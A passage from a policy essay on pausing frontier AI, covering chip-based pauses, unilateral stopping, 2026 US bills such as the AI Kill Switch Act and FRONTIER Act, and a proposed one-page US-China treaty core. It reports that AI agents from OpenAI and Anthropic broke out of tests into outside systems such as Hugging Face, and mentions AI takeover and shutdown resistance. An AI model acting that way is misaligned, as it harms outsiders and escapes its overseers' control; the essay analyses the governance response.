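But the world already has many chips that can train models, and designing and making the replacements would take time. Until then, governments would have to find and register most of the old chips and check how their owners used them. The statistician William Fithian, another co-author, argues that this is feasible because no one could hide training on the necessary scale. By his estimate, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. A cheat could hide a few hundred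 chips, but that is far below the number used for Astra.

Better training methods would erode this advantage. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two after ten years. If it improved 1.7-fold every year, the run would take about 500. The pause would probably slow these gains, because researchers often need large experiments to find them, but even at the slower rate a small company could eventually do the run. Three of the researchers write in Mint that the length of a sustainable pause depends partly on how fast efficiency improves.

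They also acknowledge that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and that the developers of approved models might become privileged monopolists. They suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still openly use chips capable of training AI models. Monitoring the factories, dealing with any monopolies and running the preserves would each require a separate institution.

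A hardwired pause would be a poor emergency measure, since its main safeguard might not exist for years. But it might last longer than an ordinary ban. A government can repeal a ban in a day, but if the old chips were gone, it would have to start making new ones before anyone could resume large-scale training.

### Whether to stop alone

The full ten-year plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so. Some people instead want individual companies or countries to stop without waiting for anyone else. In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised this strategy, which he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he argues, the world will depend on safety-minded people at the leading companies, and it will be worse off if they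 have all resigned or their companies have dropped out.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for both outcomes, but thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between them. One researcher who resigns and warns the public may do a lot for a global pause while taking little away from safety work. Oliver Habryka, who also argued with Alexander, doubts that a careful company with a lead of 6 to 12 months could solve alignment at all, and if he is right, a company that drops out gives up much less.

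A simple calculation shows how much depends on what rivals do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated Anthropic's position by supposing that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company leads, and 60 percent if anyone else does. Suppose also that a global pause would raise the chance to 95 percent, and that the careful company's decision to stop brings one about with probability p. Stopping is then better if

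0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80,

or if p is above about 57 percent. If the careful company's lead improved the chance only from 60 to 65 percent, p would need to be above only about 14 percent.

The AI Futures Project combines the two approaches. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This pause would be easy to announce, but officials might disagree for months about whether the talks had failed.

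Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who argued with Alexander about unilateral pauses, said that a conditional pause is harder for a company to carry out than a plain one. Anthropic's record supports this. It once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Keeping such a promise means defining the danger, testing for it, and accepting the result just when the model may be most valuable. If the pause also depends on competitors, the company has to know what they are doing, and OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without that knowledge. A plain pause only requires managers to tell people to stop, but they are less likely to agree to one if their competitors can carry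 on.

### Where a pause is simple

A pause is easiest to run when the people who order it also control the work. OpenAI could announce its August pause in a sentence because its managers could settle the details afterwards, one workload at a time. A government doesn't have that control over a company, so it has to write down more of the details or give an official the power to decide them.

A pause with no exceptions is also easier to check. If a government ordered the largest AI data centres to shut down completely, an inspector could check compliance by looking at their electricity use. But their customers, perhaps including hospitals and banks, would lose services they rely on. If the data centres could still serve customers, they would use about as much electricity as before, so this check would fail. If safety research could continue too, the inspector would have to understand the experiments.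 A government could order a complete shutdown on the day of a disaster, but a pause that spared customers and safety research would soon need much the same staff as a licensing regime.

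## What governments adopted after the AI incidents of 2026

No government ordered a general halt to AI training in 2026, although several had reason to consider one. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic reported similar break-ins by its models at the end of the month, and OpenAI had another incident in September. The table lists the main American responses up to early December, including some prepared earlier.

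| Date in 2026 | Measure | Form and length | What prompted it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, 15 pages | Hugging Face breach, though a draft existed before | In a House committee on 26 November |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Bill, 74 pages | A broader draft published in June | One sponsor rewriting it in November |
| July | Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Ordinary legislative session | Signed |
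| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, with a one-page summary | AI break-ins and more powerful models | Not passed by 18 November |
| 25 September | US-China channel for AI incidents | Announcement by two governments | Summit between the two presidents | Agreed |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Four voluntary commitments | Calls to regulate or slow down AI | Signed by six companies |
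| 3 November | Local limits on data centres | More than 40 ballot measures | Local opposition to data centres | Approved by voters |
| 16 November | Limits on renting chips abroad | Interim rule of the Commerce Department | Scandal over chip sales to China | Issued |
| November | Chip-export limits | Parts of four bills | The same scandal, though most of the bills are older | Proposed for the annual defence bill on 1 December |

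### A short bill and a long one on the same day

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Lieu already had a draft. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a printing stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The breach gave Lieu an occasion to introduce the bill, though the timing makes it look like the quick, simple response that people expect from a crisis.

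Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much longer bill at the same time, the FRONTIER Act, which combines reporting, audits and emergency orders. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped 22 July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that they introduced it on a Thursday, which was almost certainly 23 July, the day of Lieu's bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June instead, probably because the pair published a broader draft that month, the Great American AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act turned one part of it into a bill.

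The two bills make a good comparison because members introduced them in the same chamber on the same day, after the same event. One is five times as long as the other but took no longer to appear. Drafts of both already existed, so preparation explains their speed better than simplicity does.

The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. (If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, as in the earlier example, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.) These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and to report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order any "proportionate" action, up to a complete shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider,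 but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

The Kill Switch Act sets no limit on how long a shutdown lasts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for 90. To renew the final order, the secretary would have to make a new written finding that the model still posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could demand a hearing, and a court could review the final order. The section on these orders is about as long as the whole Kill Switch Act, and much of it protects people by restricting the official who gets the power, as in the bank rescue of 2008.

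The rest of the FRONTIER Act is a complex set of linked duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

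The department would first have to write rules for licensing the verifiers, within 180 days. The secretary could issue emergency orders while the department was still setting up the rest of the system, because the orders do not depend on these rules. The department could later raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute.

### Whether the Kill Switch Act covers the breach

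The Kill Switch Act might not have let the government act on the incident that prompted it. The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents began their attack during an evaluation, under instructions to pursue advanced hacking. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that they used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

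A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still in progress. A court might need months to decide, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

The department could not easily remove the doubt on its own. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the federal cybersecurity agency would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The bill tells the agency to update the definitions of companies and technology, but that instruction does not mention incidents. Regulators could therefore extend the law to unreleased models more easily than to accidents during tests.

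Exempting tests is sensible in itself, because a company that had to report every failure in a deliberately hostile test would have a reason to test less. But the sponsors had drafted the exemption before they knew of an accident in which a test harmed an outsider. They had two days to change it after OpenAI's disclosure and apparently did not. This is a small example of what Romano observed in financial law, where legislators in a crisis adopt ready-made solutions that fit the problem poorly.

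The longer bill fits the breach better. It treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even one that starts in a test, and its emergency orders can restrict a company's internal use of a model. But the secretary might not have been able to issue an order over Hugging Face, because the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

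### A ban that waits for a new department

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the "forthcoming" Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and introduced it 20 days later. Sanders had proposed a pause on data centres before the summer's incidents, so the idea of stopping AI development was not new to him.

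The bill is the easiest of the three to describe. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was running and had set rules. Someone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a court dissolves the company.

It would also need the most new government machinery. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause could begin before the department existed, but could not end until officials had hired staff and written the rules. AI companies would therefore have a reason to help set up the department quickly,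 while people who wanted a permanent halt would have a reason to obstruct it.

The definition could cause trouble sooner. According to the summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the permanent ban covered a product already on sale. Crowell & Moring describe other criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Many existing models can arguably speed up AI research.

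The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced "long odds" in Congress, where Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree even on weaker rules.

### More options, not fewer

Members of Congress produced more and more proposals, although crisis researchers worry that leaders under pressure consider too few options. The proposals ranged from new grounds for lawsuits to whole regulatory agencies. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed letting people sue a company if its AI agent hacks them. Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted a federal agency to write security standards for agents. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to stop models from improving themselves until the government had safeguards in place.

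Proposals also grew as the months passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and one dispute was over state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu also objected to a federal law that prevented states from going further. A short bill could provoke the same dispute, since one sentence can override every state's rules.

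### What governments put into effect

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four commitments include stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

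The accord is simple in that it has few parts and needed no vote. It is less legible, because outsiders can see whether a company has appointed an auditor but not whether its controls work. It closely fits Boin, 't Hart and McConnell's study of earlier crises, which suggests that leaders keep existing arrangements and adjust them. The companies still run their own safety programmes, and the government had also preferred voluntary measures before the breach. In June, Trump had signed an order asking developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

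The agreement with China was modest too. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel is easy to agree on, as the notification treaty was after Chernobyl, because it requires neither country to change what its companies do.

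Two long state laws imposed actual duties, but legislators had prepared them before the incidents began. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, but the state's legislature normally finishes its session in May, so members almost certainly wrote the bill before the breach.

On 3 November, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. These come closest to the simple proposals that people say will win, because a limit on construction is easy to understand. But supporters usually need months to get a measure on the ballot, so many of these campaigns must have started before July. Residents also object to data centres because of electricity prices and water use. Although the vote is good evidence that such restrictions can pass, it is weak evidence that the AI incidents helped them.

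The bill that advanced furthest in the Senate also dealt with data centres. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would change how the federal government approves construction projects and protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power. Senators introduced it in September and voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take it forward, though it still needed amendments and a final vote. Its benefit to voters is easy to explain, although it is neither a short pause nor a licensing regime for AI models.

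### Chip exports and the defence bill

A separate scandal in late October led to faster action. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was working for China and was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had already been accused of helping China get restricted chips.

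On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to a list that restricts exports to them. The department could do both without a new law because Congress had already given it power over exports. By contrast, no federal official had clear power to order an AI company to shut down a model. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were meant to fill that gap.

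Members of Congress also tried to attach parts of four bills to the annual defence bill. One of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues still described these as proposals for the final bill.

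Most of the chip bills predate the scandal by many months. The House numbers its bills in order of introduction, and the numbers show that at least three of the four came before 27 April 2026. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) dates the Senate version of that bill to 30 April. If the restrictions pass, they will show again that a crisis can revive text that was already written. They will be poor evidence on whether crises favour simple proposals, because a ban on selling chips is short but the defence bill around it is very long.

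### Why the safety bills had not passed

Presidential opposition is the most obvious explanation. Trump resisted calls for more oversight, and his party controlled both chambers. His opposition would hurt a 15-page bill as much as a 74-page one, so the outcome is weak evidence of which one Congress would otherwise have preferred. His opposition was not always decisive, however, since the speaker supported tighter limits even though the administration had allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers.

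The November election changed Congress but not the president. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If the new Congress passes a safety bill and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will look like the main obstacle, but if Democratic leaders never hold a vote, something else must be blocking the bill.

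Another explanation may be that a measure needs the AI industry's consent. The accord fits this, since the companies could have refused to sign it. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for more government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company may want national rules and still oppose a particular bill, especially one that lets an official switch off its main product. Industry consent seems to matter less when voters decide directly, since voters passed ballot measures that made it harder for AI companies to build.

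The harm may also have been too small. Nobody is known to have died in the Hugging Face breach. A crisis needs a sense of urgency, but it can happen without deaths, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident showed in 1979. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The subject mattered to these voters, but they did not necessarily see it as an emergency, and some may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Lieu tried to create a sense of urgency in August, when he said that Congress needed to pass his bill that year because AI models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

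Members of Congress treated the matter as important but not urgent. In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track AI bills. More than two months later, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. After the September 2001 attacks, by contrast, Senate leaders skipped the committee stage for the PATRIOT Act.

How much a lack of time explains what Congress did depends on which earlier law is the right comparison. On 1 December, 133 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The PATRIOT Act and the CARES Act became law within weeks, and by that standard Congress had plenty of time. But Dodd-Frank took almost two years, and Congress passed the cyber reporting law more than a year after the SolarWinds hack. For a reform of that kind, 133 days with an election campaign in the middle would be a short time.

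Some of these explanations would be easier to judge in January. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, so he will have more influence over what comes to a vote. If he then succeeds with much the same text, his position will explain the result better than the bill's length, which will not have changed.

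### How much one case can show

The record counts against the strongest form of the claim, that a simple bill will become law soon after any serious scare. It provides very little evidence on whether simple bills do better than complex ones, because no federal safety bill of either kind had passed.

Suppose a short bill has a 10 percent chance of passing within five months of such an incident, and a long one has a 2 percent chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that neither passes is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88 percent. If both bills have a 5 percent chance, the chance that neither passes is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The 2026 result, in which neither passed, was almost equally likely in both cases, so someone who believed that simple bills were five times as likely to pass would have almost no reason to change their mind.

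Even if Congress passed a law in December, it would be hard to tell whether simplicity had helped it pass. The Kill Switch Act is short but leaves much to an agency, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a simple demand but creates a cabinet department. If either passed, an observer who wanted to credit simplicity could. The incidents also kept coming, so it would be unclear which one had persuaded Congress.

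The next serious incident may be a better test of whether crises favour simple proposals, because legislators now have both a short and a long bill to choose from. After the Hugging Face incident, the sponsors of each bill already had a draft, but few of their colleagues had had time to read either. A new group of more than two dozen House members, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to investigate future AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. If its members already understand both bills when the next failure happens, the long bill's length will be much less of a disadvantage than usual.

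## AI proposals with a short core and detailed annexes

In 2026, members of Congress wrote a short AI bill and a long one, but a single measure can combine the two. A layered proposal has a short core that governments can adopt at once and detailed annexes that they can add or change later. The core states what is forbidden, who is in charge and when the annexes are due. The annexes define the terms, explain how inspectors will check compliance and set out how to revise the numbers.

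A short core with detailed annexes differs from a broad delegation such as the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force because the core forbids something from the first day. Leaders in a hurry have to agree on only a page or so, but the danger is that they never write the annexes.

### How the ozone treaties grew

The best-known layered treaties protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised in general terms to protect the layer and share research, but did not limit any chemical. The convention mattered mainly because it set out how to add protocols, annexes and amendments.

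Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits. An annex listed five CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to freeze their use of the CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries had ten more years.

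Under the protocol, governments could adjust the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority, provided that the majority also accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. An adjustment bound every member without ratification, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

Governments used these powers quickly. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Under the original timetable, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising. The protocol had also left open how to deal with countries that broke the rules, and governments had agreed on a procedure by 1992.

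Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Small island states proposed in 2009 that the protocol should cover HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon presented their own draft. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Chatham House uses the American-led draft to show that a text written years earlier can speed up agreement once the politics change.

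The draft was certainly available in advance, but it is harder to show that it sped up the agreement. Negotiators still had to bargain over separate timetables for rich countries and for two groups of developing ones. There was also no emergency in 2016, so we can learn little from the case about what leaders would do with a ready text if they had only a week.

The ozone negotiators had other advantages that AI negotiators lack. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986, when substitutes were already in sight. There are also few AI companies, but a more capable model has no obvious substitute.

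### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

Chatham House sets three conditions for an "off-the-shelf" agreement on AI. In the first draft, governments must settle the agreement's scope, main duties and general approach to enforcement. The remaining parts must be modular, so that negotiators can choose the ones that suit the crisis. Finally, governments must be ready to use existing bodies, alone or alongside new ones, to monitor and enforce the agreement.

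The first condition will be hard to meet. Chatham House believes China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to a model's weights (its parameters), so even a first draft could stall over enforcement. Chatham House also suggests leaving the complex questions of enforcement and burden-sharing until governments approve the agreement. By then, governments might be in the middle of the crisis, with little time to answer those questions.

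Its three case studies mainly support the third condition. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act, but regulators had no agreement ready on new international capital rules. They negotiated those rules, known as Basel III, after the crash.

The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, where a new national cybersecurity centre coordinated the response with private companies. Britain later reformed how it handles such attacks, but little changed internationally. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any international body with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. However, Microsoft had released a technical fix two months before the attack, and many organisations had not installed it.

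COVID-19 is the hardest case for the recommendation. Governments already had a permanent body, the World Health Organization (WHO), and a binding agreement on health emergencies, the International Health Regulations. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments mostly acted separately. Chatham House blames the WHO's weakness, public distrust and disputes over where the virus came from. These explanations are plausible, but if they are right, an agreement and an institution are not enough when governments distrust each other, as the United States and China do over AI.

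None of the three cases tests a modular treaty, because nobody had one ready. Chatham House also concludes that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally and its cause is clear. Drafters cannot control either condition, and Chatham House accepts that using a prepared text would still depend on political will at the time.

### What three AI plans settle now

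| Plan | Settled at the start | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | A ban on superintelligence, training limits, a governing council and enforcement | Exact definition of an AI chip, and details of monitoring |
| AI Futures Project's compute plan | Audited reports on how companies use their chips, and a 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Exact definition of capabilities research, and the permanent regime |
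| Radical optionality | Staff, information and legal powers for regulators | Nearly all limits on AI development |

The draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, two fewer than the treaty on early notification that followed Chernobyl. That number makes the agreement look simpler than it is, because many of the articles are long and they depend on one another. The agreement would limit new models to 10^24 FLOP of training and ban adding more than 10^23 FLOP to an existing one. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

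The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could apply that definition in advance. The compute limits also make up for this, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would therefore only have to prove how much compute someone used.

Scher and colleagues leave some definitions and the details of monitoring to annexes. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of its inspections separately with the IAEA. But the most difficult political commitments are in the main text, and a president could not responsibly accept them in an afternoon, even if officials had finished every annex. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters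 of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could attack its facilities as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues also describe one hypothetical way to adopt the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. In the second stage, they would open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them in the third stage, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. This order reduces the risk of cheating, but no limit would be in force if a disaster came early.

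*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project's plan, would put a limit in place much sooner. Each AI company would log every job on its chips and separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. It would publish each category's share of its compute after an independent auditor had verified the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. A 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would force that company to cut the research share by more than three-quarters.

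Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail. The 15 percent figure is also a matter of judgment, since the AI Futures Project has elsewhere suggested a split that would leave only 5 percent for making models more capable. Both limits would loosen as companies bought more chips. If the company in the example doubled its compute every year, 15 percent of its compute would equal 64 percent of today's total after about 2.1 years.

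Larsen and Dean think that a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable. They name two candidates, the AI Futures Project's own "AI 2040: Plan A" and MIRI's "Plan S". The title of a one-page document on Plan S describes the plan as MIRI's international agreement, which suggests that the document condenses that agreement. A core that governments could sign differs from a summary because it has to specify who will decide. A summary can leave out how inspections work because readers can look that up elsewhere.

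The cap is therefore a core whose "annex" is an entire permanent regime, which governments would have about a year to agree on. The audited reports would be useful whichever regime they chose, because a company that can misreport what its chips are doing can easily evade almost any limit on AI development.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take the opposite approach, building government capacity first and deciding on limits later. They argue that a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will be too late, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable legal powers takes years. They support almost unlimited spending on this preparation, reasoning that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost if AI turns out to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

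They oppose early limits because governments are bad at predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They think a moratorium on data centres or a treaty banning frontier AI would be bad policy, and that neither has a realistic chance of becoming law soon.

The main disagreement with MIRI is over whether waiting keeps a government's options open. Scher and colleagues argue that some options would be lost, because inspecting data centres would eventually stop being enough as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. If this is right, a government that wants to be able to halt AI development later has to start locating chips now. Winter and Bullock could accept a register of chips, since it costs companies little and doesn't stop anyone from training a model, but the two sides would still disagree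 about when to use it.

### A one-page core

The following example is for the United States and China. Officials would draft it before a crisis, and the two leaders could sign it during one.

1. **Trigger.** The agreement takes effect 72 hours after both governments invoke it through their AI-incident channel.
2. **Prohibited act.** Nobody in either country may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This includes training already under way.
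3. **Authority.** Each government names one existing department to enforce the limits at home and to answer the other government's questions within five days.
4. **Expiry.** The limits end after 180 days, or after 270 days if any annex is unfinished. They can last longer only if both governments agree.
5. **Annexes.** Officials complete the definitions by day 30, a register of large chip clusters by day 120 and rules for inspections by day 150.

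If the two governments can decide when to invoke the agreement, it does not need to define a catastrophe. A definition could leave out relevant events. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident, for example, may exclude the Hugging Face breach. Either government could refuse to invoke the agreement, but a government that does not want a pause is unlikely to enforce one well.

EU law already uses the figure of 10^25 FLOP, so companies know how to count towards it. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, the agreement would expire before a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be trained within the limit. The smaller allowance, which comes from MIRI's draft, would let a company correct a dangerous fault in a model it already has. For Llama 3.1, it would be about 0.25% of the compute used in the original training. Companies could keep serving customers with existing models.

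Existing departments can start work at once. In the United States, the Commerce Department is an obvious choice, but Congress would have to give it the power to stop a private company's training run, preferably before a crisis. The president's signature alone would not be enough.

The expiry clause deals with two ways a government could gain by refusing to finish the annexes. If the limits always ended on day 180, a government that disliked them could stall until then. If they lasted until the annexes were complete, a government that wanted a permanent halt could stall indefinitely. The 90-day extension removes the reward for waiting until day 180, and the final date prevents stalling from making the halt permanent.

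Definitions come first because companies need to know within weeks what counts as training. MIRI's draft also allows 120 days to find and register large clusters. The timetable is realistic only if officials already have drafts of all three annexes. For about five months, until inspections begin, each government would have to rely on satellites, informants and companies' own reports to check on the other, so the agreement would depend mostly on trust.

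### What could go wrong

Governments have signed a core agreement before and failed to add the detailed rules. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The layered design alone therefore does not explain the success of the ozone treaties.

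One remedy is to hold back the core until the annexes are ready. When the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, they left the disputed rules on sharing virus samples to an annex, and no country could sign the agreement until the members had settled that annex. This stops the core from taking effect without its details, but gives up the speed a core is meant to provide. An expiry date suits an emergency better. The core can take effect at once, and if negotiators don't agree on the annexes in time, it ends instead of leaving people with a false sense of safety.

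A poorly chosen initial limit could also be hard to correct. The members of the Montreal Protocol could outvote a country that opposed a change, but in an agreement between two rivals, neither can outvote the other. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body could change a limit immediately if delay was dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so a country that benefited from a loose limit could block any lasting attempt to tighten it.

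Drafters could instead write a limit that tightens automatically. To match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 5.8 × 10^24 after six months and 3.3 × 10^24 after a year. The reductions would stop only if both governments agreed. If efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the limit would become stricter than intended, which would give both a reason to negotiate.

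A rival might sign the core for the good publicity and then contest every annex. The core can penalise this. In MIRI's draft, owners have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, so a government that blocked inspections would have to shut down its own data centres. Such a rule would add only a sentence to the one-page core, but each country's armed forces would probably object to it. The United States and China would also have to enforce it, mostly by each threatening to resume training if the other cheated.

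Finally, officials may have planned for a different crisis. A training limit would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the company had already trained the model. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which requires more invasive monitoring.

Modular drafting is meant to solve this problem. Officials could prepare one module that halts training, another that restricts a particular model and a third for AI-assisted biological weapons, and leaders would adopt whichever they needed. Some modules would not require a treaty. For example, Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. But each extra module gives hurried leaders another option to understand, so a few that officials have rehearsed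 would probably be more useful than a complete set.
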